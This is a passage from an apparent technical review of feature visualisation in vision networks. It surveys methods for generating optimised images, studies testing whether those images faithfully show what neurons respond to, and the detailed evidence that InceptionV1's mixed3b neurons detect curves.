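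*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches activations to those of real images instead of maximising them. It takes real reference images, such as the image patches that most excite a neuron, and searches for a new image that produces a similar spread of activations in selected earlier layers. To compare two spreads, it sorts each set of activations and pairs them by rank, largest with largest. For example, if a neuron's activations at three positions are 5, 1 and 3 in the new image and 2, 0 and 9 in the reference, the optimisation pushes the 5 towards 9, the 3 towards 2 and the 1 towards 0. An image that repeats the same motif everywhere has too many high activations to match a typical photograph, so the method discourages the repetition common in older visualisations.

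This brings back the problem of correlation, since a patch with a bird's beak may also contain grass. To reduce it, Görgün and colleagues multiply each activation by an estimate of its relevance to the chosen neuron, so grass gets little weight if it doesn't affect the neuron. The result depends on how good these estimates are. For an inner neuron, the method takes two to three minutes per image. The researchers report that people find their images easier to understand than those of earlier methods, including MACO, but that complex spatial arrangements remain difficult for all these methods.

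Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, question the aim of finding one best image. They argue that maximisation leads to extreme images unlike any photograph, while collecting photographs above some threshold of activation tends to give ones that only just pass it. They propose to draw samples from a modified distribution of natural images:

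$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}$$

Here $p(x)$ is how likely an image is to occur naturally, $s(x)$ is the neuron's activation on that image, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the sampling favours high activations. With $\beta = 0$, the samples are ordinary images. With $\beta = 1$, an image with an activation of 3 is about 20 times as likely to be sampled as an equally common image with an activation of 0. Zhou and colleagues prove that, of all distributions with the same average activation, this one is closest to the distribution of natural images by a standard measure of the difference between distributions.

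The distribution of real images, $p(x)$, has no known formula, so one method approximates it with a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image by removing the noise in small steps. At each step, the method also steers the image towards a higher activation. Because single neurons often respond to several things at once, the method is applied instead to features extracted by a variant of a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned directions. As with earlier learned priors, a realistic detail in a sample may be there because it activates the feature, or because it usually accompanies something that does in the diffusion model's training images.

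## Whether the optimised images can be trusted

Suppose an optimised image is full of dog fur. Someone might conclude that fur excites the neuron, that the neuron responds to fur in ordinary photographs, or that anyone who studies the image can predict how the neuron will respond to a new photograph. Any of these claims could be true while another is false, so researchers have had to test them separately. The evidence is strongest for the first claim and much weaker for the other two.

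### What excites the neuron

Anyone can check that an optimised image excites its neuron by running the image through the network and reading the activation, which is usually far higher than any photograph produces. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) found a large gap between the activations from optimised images and photographs in ResNet-50, a convolutional network much deeper than InceptionV1. The gap was smaller in a version whose training made it more resistant to adversarial examples, and for some neurons in that version a photograph produced a slightly higher activation than the optimised image.

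Identifying which part of the image causes the activation is harder. A person sees fur or a face, but part of the activation may come from fine texture that the person ignores. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) describes an example in TRIBE v2, a model that predicts, from a video, the activity an fMRI scanner would record at about 20,000 points on the surface of the brain. Bladon and Bent optimised still images for seven brain areas, including the fusiform face area, which responds more to faces than to other things. A greyscale image with recognisable facial features gave this area a predicted activation of 0.339. A colour image made in the same way gave 0.343, but fine pink and teal texture covered the face, and Bladon and Bent attribute part of the activation to that texture. Because the two activations are almost equal, we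 can't tell from them alone how much the face contributed.

Bladon and Bent ran the search five times for each area. For the face area, all five images contained facial features, but the clearest face did not have the highest activation. This observation is informal, because they judged the images by eye and had replaced one of the five with the clearest face their method had produced. They recommend choosing representative images by inspection rather than by activation. The risk is that someone who picks the most face-like image for a face area will find a face even if something else excites the area more.

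The optimised greyscale image also excited the face area about four times as much as the one face photograph they tried, which scored 0.080. An image this extreme may show little about the neuron's weaker responses. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) mentions the criticism that optimised images can miss features that produce, say, 70 per cent of the maximum activation. If cat faces give a neuron an activation of 10 and car doors give it 7, a single optimised image may contain only cats. The 2017 researchers' diversity term can reveal some of these other features.

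### How the neuron behaves on photographs

A neuron can have a normal-looking optimised image even if it never responds to a photograph. In an earlier version of their paper, from 2023, Geirhos and colleagues counted silent units, which output zero for every image in ImageNet's training set. In three ResNets, 2.28 to 4.36 per cent of the units were silent, although their optimised images looked like those of other units.

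Many of these units are silent because of batch normalisation, a step that rescales and shifts a neuron's weighted sum by learned amounts before the ReLU. Suppose the rescaled sum never exceeds 6 on any photograph and the shift is −8. The result is always negative, so the ReLU sets it to zero. But an optimised image can be unlike ordinary photographs, and if it raises the rescaled sum to 30, the neuron outputs 22. This image correctly shows what would excite the neuron, but the neuron contributes nothing when the network classifies a photograph.

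This objection hardly affects the early work on InceptionV1. Geirhos and colleagues found only 11 silent units in that network and no silent channels. The early papers use "neuron" to mean a channel, so every neuron in that sense responds to some photograph at some position.

Their main test does concern InceptionV1. They reasoned that if an optimised image for the class "cat" explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same neurons on the way to the last layer as a photograph of a cat. To compare two images, they ranked all the values in a layer from highest to lowest for each image and computed how well the rankings agreed. This measure is Spearman's rank correlation. Without ties, it is

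$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of values and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of value $i$. For example, take four neurons that output 9, 4, 2 and 0 for one cat photograph and 50, 7, 8 and 1 for another. The ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 3, 2, 4. The squared differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones give about 0, and reversed ones give −1.

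Even two photographs of cats activate somewhat different neurons, so a correlation means little without something to compare it with. Geirhos and colleagues therefore rescaled the results for each layer:

$$s = \frac{\rho_{\text{vis}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}{\rho_{\text{same}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}$$

Here $\rho_{\text{vis}}$ is the average correlation between optimised images and photographs of the same class, $\rho_{\text{same}}$ is the average between photographs of the same class, and $\rho_{\text{diff}}$ is the average between photographs of different classes. A score of 1 means the optimised images are as similar to photographs of their class as those photographs are to each other. A score of 0 means the optimised images are no more similar to those photographs than photographs of other classes are.

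They estimated that comparing photographs of every pair of classes at every stage of the network would take about 1,800 years of computing, so they chose 10 classes at random, made 10 optimised images for each, and compared a sample of the pairs. The score stayed close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In the middle of the network, photographs of cats were about as different from optimised images of cats as from photographs of pizza. Two other measures of similarity gave the same pattern.

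The low scores in the earliest layers are not very worrying, since Geirhos and colleagues accept that an optimised image can be a good explanation even if its edges and colours differ from those in a photograph. The low scores in later layers are more serious, because the 2017 researchers had described neurons there as detecting parts of objects.

A reviewer asked whether the optimised images failed simply because they are unlike the photographs the network was trained on. Geirhos and colleagues tested this by computing the same baselines for two other collections. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet but is harder for standard networks, and NINCO contains only objects outside ImageNet's classes. In both, images of the same class were much more similar to each other than the optimised images were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. So if unfamiliarity explains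 the failure, the optimised images must be far less familiar to the network than photographs of new kinds of object.

That is quite possible, because all these collections consist of photographs. Even photographs of different things share features such as natural colours, plain backgrounds and a main object near the centre, and an optimised image may lack all of these. It could activate the same cat-specific neurons as a photograph of a cat and still score 0, because lacking those shared features could lower its score as much as the cat-specific neurons raise it. A low score therefore shows that the network processes the image unusually, but not that the cat features in the image are wrong.

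The test also covers only units in the last layer, each of which stands for one class. Geirhos and colleagues chose them because everyone knows what a "cat" unit should respond to. But the circuits researchers relied heavily on images for neurons deep inside the network. A curve detector in mixed3b has only four main layers below it, and results for class units don't show whether its optimised image takes an unusual route through them. Geirhos and colleagues add that other networks might give different results.

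An optimised image could also pass the test and still be misleading. Suppose all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, and a neuron detects only the grass. A realistic optimised image of a cow on grass would pass because it would activate the same neurons as the photographs, but it would wrongly suggest that the neuron detects cows.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that optimised images do not explain how networks process natural images, but their test can't support so strong a conclusion for inner neurons. Their practical advice is more moderate. They recommend using the images to form hypotheses but not to confirm them, and always combining them with other methods, such as looking at photographs that excite the neuron. They also show that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its optimised images mislead while its outputs on photographs barely change, so outside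 auditors shouldn't rely on these images.

### What a maximum can guarantee

Better optimisation might produce images that pass the path test, so Geirhos and colleagues also asked what a viewer could learn from a perfect search. They treat an image as a list of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, and a neuron as a function $f$ that gives each image an output between 0 and 1. The viewer gets the images with the highest and lowest outputs, along with both output values. Together, these four items are $\Phi(f)$. The viewer uses some rule $D$ to predict the neuron's output for every other image from $\Phi(f)$.

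One rule needs no skill. If the viewer always guesses halfway between the lowest and highest outputs, the error is never more than half the range. The theorem is that no rule can guarantee anything better. For every rule $D$ and every function $f$ of a given kind, there is another function $f'$ of the same kind with $\Phi(f') = \Phi(f)$ and

$$\sup_{x}\,\bigl|f'(x) - D(\Phi(f'))(x)\bigr| \;\ge\; \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2}$$

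The left side is the largest error over all possible images. The result holds for arbitrary functions, neural networks, networks that fit some training set as well as possible, and functions made of straight pieces. It even holds for functions that never decrease when a pixel gets brighter. A companion theorem shows that, unless the function is constant, the viewer can't reliably predict even whether an output will be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

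Two functions of a single pixel show why. Both output 0 when the pixel is 0 and 1 when it is 1. One rises slowly to 0.1 as the pixel goes to 0.9, then steeply to 1. The other rises steeply to 0.9 as the pixel goes to 0.1, then slowly to 1. The viewer gets the same information about both, but with the pixel at 0.5, one outputs about 0.06 and the other about 0.94. A guess of 0.5 is wrong by 0.44 in both cases, and any other guess is worse for one of them. Sharper bends can bring this error arbitrarily close to half the range. Both functions are simple, since each consists of two straight lines and a couple of ReLUs can compute it.

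Knowing more about the function helps less than one might expect. If the viewer knows the fastest rate at which the output can change, images close to the maximum must also have high outputs. But for one pixel, this stops helping in general once the permitted rate is twice the average slope between the lowest and highest points. Even if the function is a weighted sum of two or more pixels, its lowest and highest points don't determine its other outputs. The sums $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$ and $0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$ are both lowest when the two pixels are 0 and highest when both are 1, but for the input (1, 0) the first gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1.

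That last case depends on letting each pixel take any value from 0 to 1. If the search compares only inputs of the same length, as the earliest version of the method did, the two sums have different best inputs. Limiting the length would not remove the problem for nonlinear functions, and neurons beyond the first layer are nonlinear because of the ReLUs below them.

The theorem therefore shows that nobody can be certain, from the extreme images alone, how an unknown neuron behaves on other images. For every neuron that viewers read correctly, there is a possible neuron with the same extreme images that they would read wrongly. But training on photographs might rarely produce the misleading kind, so viewers could still usually be right about the neurons in trained networks. Geirhos and colleagues leave this open. They point out that their counterexamples are simple enough for training to produce,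 but how often it does so would be very hard to work out.

The theorem also does little to limit researchers who have more than the images. Anyone with InceptionV1's weights can compute a neuron's output for any image, so the neuron is not an unknown function in the theorem's sense, although having the weights doesn't mean understanding them. *Feature Visualization* had already acknowledged in 2017 that the method alone "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding", and presented it as a building block to combine with other tools. Looking at photographs that excite the neuron is one such tool, but it doesn't restore the guarantee. Geirhos and colleagues say their results extend to the top five or ten photographs, because two simple functions can share all those peaks and still differ near them.

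### Whether the images help people predict

Borowski and colleagues tested how well people can predict what activates a neuron in InceptionV1 when they are shown images optimised with the 2017 method. One experiment had 10 participants and another had 23. In each trial, the participant saw two photographs, one that activates a certain neuron very strongly and one that activates it very weakly, and had to choose the one that activates it more. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. In some trials, participants saw only these two photographs. In the others, they also saw reference images for the same neuron, which were either optimised images or other photographs.

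Participants chose correctly in 82 per cent of trials with optimised images and 92 per cent with photographs, which the researchers had included only as a simple baseline. With no reference images, they were close to chance. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with optimised images, and more often very confident. Participants who knew convolutional networks did no better than the others. Results were similar for randomly chosen neurons and for neurons that the 2017 article had presented as especially interpretable, which is some evidence that the published examples were not unusually easy.

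So optimised images carry information about how neurons in the middle of the network respond to photographs. But 82 per cent is close to the best score we could expect, because the researchers deliberately made the task easy by pairing photographs from opposite extremes. When participants saw only one strongly activating reference image, as readers of an article often do, they scored 65 per cent with an optimised image and 73 per cent with a photograph.

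Photographs have an advantage over optimised images in Borowski and colleagues' task because they can help participants choose correctly without showing them what the neuron detects. If a neuron detects dogs and most of its top photographs show a dog on grass, a participant who wrongly thinks it detects grass will still tend to pick the right photograph. Optimised images were supposed to prevent this mistake, but the task doesn't test whether they do.

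In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann (2021) tested whether optimised images help people understand what activates a neuron. The test covered part of a photograph, such as a dog's head, and asked people to predict how this would change the neuron's activation. Someone who thinks that a dog detector detects grass should make wrong predictions. In a large online experiment and further tests with experts, people who had seen optimised images were right 68 per cent of the time, against 60 per cent for people who had seen no reference images. The optimised images helped a little, but had no substantial advantage over simpler kinds of reference image.

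This is the most direct evidence against the claim that optimisation isolates causes. However, it measures what people learn from an image, which can be less than the image contains. If an optimised image contains both eyes and fur, viewers may be unable to tell which of them excites the neuron, even if neither is there by accident.

Zimmermann worked on all the critical studies described so far, but a separate group, Fel and colleagues, also found no significant benefit from the 2017 method's images.

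The scores above chance don't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the theorem allows people to be right about particular neurons. It also suggests that simpler functions should be easier to interpret, which Geirhos and colleagues checked on 84 InceptionV1 units. The human scores came from a larger project by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). For each unit, Geirhos and colleagues started the search from photographs that already excited it and measured how sharply the search changed direction from step to step. People did better on units whose searches began in a straighter line (a rank correlation of −0.36 between the angle and the score). But a second measure, how far the whole search path deviated from a straight line, had no relation to the scores, and Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

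### What the network does with the neuron's output

Even a completely accurate optimised image would leave out part of a neuron's function, because the image depends only on the weights between the pixels and the neuron. Changing the weights that carry the neuron's output to later layers would not change the image.

Calling a neuron a "fur detector" describes what it responds to, but its role in the network also depends on its outgoing connections. Suppose a fur detector has an activation of 3 on some photograph. If it connects to a dog detector with a weight of 0.4, it adds 1.2 to that neuron's pre-activation. If it connects to a car detector with a weight of −0.4, it subtracts 1.2, so fur also counts as evidence against cars. If all its outgoing weights were zero, it would still detect fur, but it would have no effect on the rest of the network. The optimised image is the same in all three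 cases.

Leavitt and Morcos, quoted by Geirhos and colleagues, warned in 2020 that visualisations can encourage people to assume that a neuron is responsible for a clearly defined part of the network's task. Borowski and colleagues cite an earlier suggestion by Morcos and others that easily understood neurons matter less to a network than the rest. If so, the neurons with the clearest pictures would be a poor guide to how the network works. Optimised images can't show what a neuron contributes to the network, however good they are, so researchers have to read its outgoing weights, or remove it and measure what changes.

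## Testing what a neuron detects, with curve detectors as the example

The InceptionV1 researchers tested ten neurons in mixed3b far more thoroughly than any others in the early work, and concluded that these neurons detect curves. They expected to understand the group in a week but spent months on it. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) describes curve detectors as probably the best characterised neurons in the network.

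Each of the ten curve detectors responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, and responds most to curves that face a different way from the others. The researchers excluded neurons that use curves to detect something larger, such as a circle or a spiral, and neurons that mainly respond to straight lines or sharp corners.

The researchers chose curves partly because curve detectors fall between edge detectors, which most of the field accepted, and detectors for ears or cars, which many doubted. Curves are also easy to draw, so researchers can make as many test images as they like, and only a few layers separate the neurons from the pixels. Detecting curves is still far from trivial, because conventional computer vision has no fully reliable way to find them in natural photographs.

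### Four claims and seven arguments

The statement that a neuron detects curves can mean several things. Cammarata and colleagues separated four claims:

- Causality: the curve itself excites the neuron, rather than something that tends to occur alongside curves.
- Generality: the neuron responds to many kinds of curve, over a wide range of radii and regardless of colour, brightness or texture.
- Purity: the neuron isn't polysemantic and has no meaningful second function.
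- Family: the neurons together cover all orientations.

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that the neurons are curve detectors. The table shows what each of the first four mainly supports. The last three depend on the weights.

| Argument | Evidence | Main claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Feature visualisation | Optimised images for these neurons reliably contain curves | Causality |
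| 2. Dataset examples | Photographs that strongly excite a neuron show curves in the expected orientation, and moderate activations go with less perfect curves | Purity |
| 3. Synthetic examples | The neurons respond as expected to drawn curves, and only weakly to straight lines and sharp corners | Generality |
| 4. Joint tuning | As a photograph rotates, one neuron stops responding and the next one starts | Family |
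| 5–7. Weights | How earlier neurons build the detectors, how later neurons use them, and how a handwritten copy behaves | |

Olah and colleagues accept that these arguments don't rule out a second kind of stimulus that occasionally excites the neurons, but conclude that any such stimulus must be rare or cause weaker activations. They also think the arguments meet the standards of evidence in neuroscience, where dataset examples, synthetic examples and tuning curves are classic methods.

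The first argument supports purity more strongly than the table suggests. Every search for an image that excites a curve neuron produced curves, even with the diversity term, which rewards differences between images. If one of these neurons responded about equally to curves and to cat faces, some of the images should have contained cat faces. But optimised images can miss weaker responses, so the researchers also had to study the neuron's whole range of activations on photographs. Because some of this work was manual, they did it for only one neuron, 3b:379 (number 379 in mixed3b).

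### What excites 3b:379 in photographs

Cammarata and colleagues first found that 3b:379 fires (has an activation above zero) in only 11 per cent of cases across the dataset. Its average pre-activation is about −200. They looked at pre-activations because the ReLU turns every negative value into zero, which hides whether the neuron was close to firing or strongly inhibited.

The positive activations follow an exponential distribution, so strong activations are very rare. Activations become rarer by the same factor with each equal step upwards. For example, if an activation of 200 were half as common as one of 100, then one of 300 would be half as common as one of 200.

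The researchers then picked photographs at random from each part of the range. Those with the highest activations contained curves like the one in the neuron's optimised image. Weak activations came from curves that were too flat or slightly off the preferred orientation. Pre-activations near zero mostly came from straight lines or images without arcs, and sometimes from curves about 45 degrees off. The most negative values came from curves more than 45 degrees off. So the neuron's response changes gradually with the shape, and curves that face the wrong way inhibit it more than images with no curve.

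Many of the photographs that excited 3b:379 most were of clocks. From the photographs alone, someone might decide that it detects clocks. To find out which part of a photograph was responsible, the researchers used attribution, which divides a neuron's response among its inputs. The pre-activation of a neuron in mixed3b is a sum over the neurons of mixed3a, so each of those contributes its activation times its weight:

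$$\text{contribution of neuron } c \text{ at offset } (i,j) = W_{c,k}(i,j)\; a_c(x+i,\,y+j)$$

Suppose an early curve detector has an activation of 5 and a weight of 0.6, and a line detector has an activation of 4 and a weight of −0.25. The curve detector contributes 3 and the line detector contributes −1. With a bias of −0.5, the pre-activation is 1.5, and it is positive because of the early curve detector. A neuron with a large weight contributes nothing if it is inactive, so attribution can differ between photographs even though the weights stay the same.

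A list of hundreds of such contributions is hard to read, so Cammarata and colleagues used feature visualisation to turn each list into an image that excites the same mixed3a neurons in proportion to the sizes of their contributions, ignoring signs. The resulting images showed curves, which supports the claim that the curves in the photographs excite the neuron, not the clocks as such.

Attribution is simple and widely accepted for a sum like this one, but the contributions here are only approximate, because the multiplied-out weights for this branch leave out one ReLU. The pictures also ignore the signs of the contributions, so a curve in a picture might have inhibited the neuron. And because feature visualisation produces the pictures, they are not entirely independent of the first argument.

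### Labelling photographs by hand

The photographs selected by activation could still have misled the researchers, because anyone who knows that a photograph excited a curve detector will probably look for a curve in it. Nick Cammarata therefore labelled over 800 images without seeing their activations. The researchers had drawn a fixed number at random from each band of activations 100 units wide. He sorted them into four groups:

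- curve: a curve close to the neuron's preferred orientation, across most of the width of the image
- imperfect curve: a similar curve with at least one significant defect, such as being too flat or having an angle in it
- opposing curve: a curve more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation
- unrelated: no curve

The labels separated clearly by activation. This is better evidence than a set of the photographs that activate the neuron most, because it includes photographs that activated it weakly or not at all. Many later tests cover less of the activation range. *Beyond Top Activations* criticises crowdsourced evaluations of neuron explanations for typically using only the inputs that activate a neuron most. Gorton avoided this problem by drawing photographs from ten intervals between zero and the highest activation.

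However, many of the images that excited 3b:379 had no curve or an imperfect one, according to Cammarata's labels. The researchers made attribution pictures for these images and found subtle curves in many of them. They concluded that the neuron is sometimes better at finding curves than a person. After labeling hundreds of curves, Cammarata had begun to see afterimages, and he couldn't always tell whether a faint curve was really there.

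The explanation is plausible, but the attribution pictures are weak evidence for it. Early curve detectors in mixed3a are among the neurons that most excite 3b:379, so a picture of what excited 3b:379 will often contain something like a curve, even if the early detectors were responding to noise. Cammarata, one of the researchers who proposed that the neuron detects curves, was the only person who labelled the images, so the study has no estimate of the labelling error rate. A second person who didn't know the hypothesis could have labelled the same images, and the disagreements between the two would have provided an estimate.

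### Whether weak activations matter

The researchers had sampled equally from each activation band, although some bands contain far more images than others. When they weighted the labels by how common each activation is in ImageNet, the strong activations were too rare to see on the graph, and 3b:379 fired weakly or not at all on most of the images labelled as curves. This looks like evidence against 3b:379 being a curve detector, especially since the label covered only curves in roughly the neuron's orientation.

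A small error rate could produce the same result. Suppose a neuron fires strongly on 1,000 of a million image patches, and 900 of these contain a suitable curve. If 1 per cent of the other 999,000 patches get the label "curve" by mistake, they add 9,990 labelled curves, so 92 per cent of all labelled curves are outside the strong activations. The sampling makes this worse, because if 20 labelled images represent a band with 30 per cent of the dataset, one mistaken label counts as 1.5 per cent, or 15,000 of the million patches.

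For this reason Cammarata and colleagues did not report recall, the share of all curves that the neuron finds. They attributed the result at least partly to labelling errors and to the rarity of clear curves in photographs. We can't tell from their data how many of the apparent misses were real.

They also questioned whether frequency is the right way to judge a neuron. Later layers receive activations multiplied by weights, so a common but tiny activation may matter less than a rare and large one. They measured each activation's contribution to the expected value, which is the activation times the probability that it occurs:

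$$\mathbb{E}[a] = \sum_a a\,p(a)$$

A hypothetical neuron has an activation of 1,000 on 1 per cent of inputs, 50 on another 10 per cent, and zero on the rest. The strong activations contribute 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 to its average activation, and the weak ones contribute 0.10 × 50 = 5. The weak activations are ten times as common, but the strong ones supply two thirds of the average.

For neuron 3b:379, the researchers split each activation level's contribution to the expected activation among the four labels. Curves and imperfect curves together accounted for 55 per cent. The researchers thought the other 45 per cent came from labelling errors and noisy images that made the neuron misfire.

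The exponential distribution gives an idea of which activations this measure favours. If the average activation when the neuron fires is $s$, the share of the expected value that comes from activations above $t$ is

$$\Bigl(1 + \frac{t}{s}\Bigr)e^{-t/s}$$

Half of the total comes from activations above about 1.68 times $s$, which are the strongest 19 per cent of firings, or about 2 per cent of all cases for a neuron that fires in 11 per cent of them. Activations above five times $s$ supply only 4 per cent of the total. The measure therefore gives most weight to fairly ordinary activations and little to the extreme ones that best match the optimised image.

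A good reason to use expected value is that the next layer's neurons add up their weighted inputs, so a neuron's average contribution is proportional to its average activation. Some later steps, such as max pooling, give strong activations even more influence.

However, a neuron that always output 50 would have a high expected value without helping the network distinguish between images, because changing the next layer's biases could have the same effect. We could emphasise variation by squaring the activations first. In the example above, the strong activations would then supply 98 per cent of the total instead of two thirds. The result depends a lot on the measure, and the 55 per cent doesn't directly measure how much the network uses the neuron to detect curves.

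A sceptic can also say that 55 per cent is barely more than half and includes images with a significant defect. Cammarata and colleagues answer that edges and angles weakly excite the neuron because they partly match a curve, so these responses are a side effect of detecting curves rather than a second function. This is reasonable, but it makes the purity claim easier to defend because it lets them count many responses to other shapes as part of curve detection.

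In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how neurons affect a network's answers. They set each channel in ResNet-50 to zero in turn and recorded how accuracy and loss (a measure of the network's error) changed on each image. For the average neuron, the 10 per cent of images with the highest activations accounted for 31 per cent of the total effect, and the top half for 77 per cent. In the first layer, the top 10 per cent accounted for only 12 per cent, close to the 10 per cent expected if every image mattered equally.

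Weak activations can also have a different meaning from strong ones. One neuron in the last group of layers responded strongly to snow and skiing, and less strongly to dog-like animals. Someone who looked only at the photographs that activated it most would have missed its response to the animals.

These results don't transfer directly to 3b:379. Oikarinen and Weng ranked whole images by a channel's average activation over all positions, so a photograph with one perfect curve could rank below one with many faint ones. They also added up the sizes of all changes, helpful or harmful, so any small incidental effects counted too. A closer test would remove only the weak activations of 3b:379 and measure how the network's answers change.

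### Drawing curves and angles

Photographs contain almost every kind of curve, but the curves aren't labeled by radius or orientation. So Cammarata and colleagues drew their own curves, varied the orientation and curvature in small steps, and displayed the activations of 3b:379 as a heat map. The idea came from similar experiments on curve-detecting cells in animals.

Simple drawings of curves raised the neuron's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its dataset average when their orientation and curvature were similar to those in its optimised image. This is some of the best evidence that curves cause the neuron to fire, because the researchers decided what to draw before measuring the response. A plain drawing is also far less likely than an optimised image to contain fine texture that excites the neuron unnoticed.

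The strong activations formed a triangle on the heat map because the neuron responds to a wider range of orientations when the curve is tighter. An arc of length $L$ and radius $r$ turns through an angle of $L/r$ radians. An arc 60 pixels long turns through about 14 degrees if its radius is 240 pixels, 57 degrees if it is 60, and 115 degrees if it is 30. The tighter arc contains more directions, so part of it is more likely to match what the neuron detects. At the extremes, a straight line has only one direction and a circle has all of them.

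The researchers also drew filled shapes and used different colours. The results confirmed that the neuron's response depends little on such details, as the photographs had suggested.

The neuron tolerates a wide range of radii, and even straight edges in a narrow range of orientations partly excite it, so it might respond to almost any shape with an edge in the right direction. The researchers tested this with drawings of two straight edges that meet at an angle. On the heat map, the activations formed two distinct lines, each where one edge matched the direction of the neuron's preferred curve. The activations were highest where the lines met, which is where the whole shape looked most like the preferred curve.

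They then made a series of drawings in which the corner gradually became a smooth arc. The highest activation increased with every step towards the arc. This supports the claim that 3b:379 responds more strongly to curves than to angles, though it does respond to angles. The researchers couldn't draw every possible shape, and they chose angles as a good test case.

The heat maps also showed thin wisps running through the triangle, where a tiny change in the orientation or curvature of a drawing changed the activation by several standard deviations. A person would barely notice some of these changes to the drawing. Cammarata and colleagues described curve detectors as fragile, and found the same problem in edge detectors as early as conv2d1.

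This weakens the generality claim, because the neuron responds to a wide variety of curves but not reliably to every one. A drop of 5 standard deviations would still leave a very strong response if it started at 20, but could leave none if it started at 5. The researchers found these jumps by varying only two properties, so they expected that changing individual pixels could cause worse ones.

They did not explain the fragility. One later hypothesis attributes such fragility to superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. The features then interfere with one another, so a small change in the image could affect many at once. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, use evidence from toy models and a ResNet to argue that superposition may be a major cause of adversarial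 examples. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but that networks can also be vulnerable without it. These findings don't settle whether superposition explains the wisps for curve detectors.

### Rotating a curve through the family

The orientation tests began with photographs that strongly excite one curve neuron. The researchers rotated each photograph and recorded the activations of all the curve neurons at every angle. A plot of a neuron's activation against the angle is called its tuning curve. Each tuning curve had a single bump, roughly the shape of a normal distribution, centred on the neuron's preferred orientation. As the photograph rotated, one neuron's activation fell while the next neuron's rose.

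Rotation changes the direction of a curve but leaves its colour and texture almost the same. If the neuron had been responding to the colour of clock faces, it should have kept firing as the curve rotated. The test therefore supports the causality claim as well as the family claim. Olah and colleagues credit the neuroscientist Brian Wandell with pressing them in 2019 on tuning curves and the importance of families.

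Cammarata and colleagues compared whole families of neurons using radial tuning curves, which plot each neuron's response to drawn curves around a circle. The direction from the centre gives the curve's orientation and the distance gives the activation, so each neuron's plot looks like a petal. Later researchers have reused this plot, as *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) does for curve detectors in a vision transformer.

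The petals for mixed3b leave two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom, so the family claim is not strictly true of the ten neurons alone. Cammarata and colleagues noted that other neurons in the layer, which respond to curves in two different orientations, help fill the gaps. Gorton later found more curve detectors spread across several neurons. In *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), Fel, Jacobs and colleagues argue that the separate neurons are fragments of one continuous representation of orientation.

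InceptionV1 has curve detectors in four consecutive layers, from conv2d2 to mixed4a, and their behaviour changes with depth. Those in conv2d2 include detectors for several small curves nested inside one another. The conv2d2 detectors also respond weakly to curves rotated 180 degrees from their preferred orientation, which the researchers called echoes. The detectors in mixed3a still have echoes, but those in mixed3b have none.

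In mixed4a, it is hard to say what counts as a curve detector. Neuron 4a:406 looks like a detector for upward-facing curves, but it also responds at two other angles. The photographs that excite it show the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle, so the researchers preferred to describe it as a detector for tilted circles in three dimensions. If they had tested it only with drawn curves, they might have called it an impure curve detector. They accepted that such descriptions are partly a matter of judgement.

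### Combing

Short lines at right angles to a curve also excite curve detectors, whether they point inwards or outwards. In the optimised images, these lines stick out from the curve like the teeth of a comb, so the researchers called the effect combing. It also produced unwanted perpendicular lines along the edges when they used attribution to trace curves in photographs.

Cammarata and colleagues suggested several possible explanations for combing but did not clearly favour any of them. Many curved objects have perpendicular lines, such as the spokes of a wheel or the marks around a clock face. Combing might also help later neurons detect fur. Or the perpendicular lines might increase the contrast between a curve and its surroundings, since the neuron responds best when the two differ.

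The last explanation is that combing is a by-product of a convenient way to build the detector. A curve detector has to distinguish a single curve from a repeating texture of parallel lines, and it could do this partly through an excitatory input that parallel lines switch off. If this input normally adds 2 to the pre-activation, switching it off removes only 2, because a ReLU's output can't go below zero. A direct negative weight would have no such limit. If the input responds to perpendicular lines, these lines would excite the curve detector even though the network has no particular use for that response.

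These explanations have different consequences for the purity claim. If combing is a by-product, it is only a quirk of how the neuron detects curves, but if later neurons use it to detect fur, curve detectors have a second function. The researchers also found combing in line detectors and most other shape detectors that build on lines, so wheels and clocks are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

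## Reading an algorithm from the weights, from edges to curves

Tests with images show what makes a curve detector fire, but researchers have to read the weights to find out how the network computes the response. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues report that the curve detectors in mixed3b get most of their input from line detectors and smaller, cruder curve detectors. Those combine edges, so an explanation of the curve detectors has to cover five layers, from conv2d0 to mixed3b.

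### How to read a grid of weights

The weights between two convolutional layers have four indices: the earlier neuron, the later neuron, and the horizontal and vertical offsets between their positions. If we choose one earlier and one later neuron, the weights between them form a small grid, with one entry for each pair of offsets. For a five-by-five kernel, the middle entry applies when the two neurons are at the same position in the image, and the top left entry applies when the earlier neuron is two steps up and two steps to the left. When the earlier neuron fires at a given position, it excites the later one if the entry for that position is positive and inhibits it if the entry is negative.

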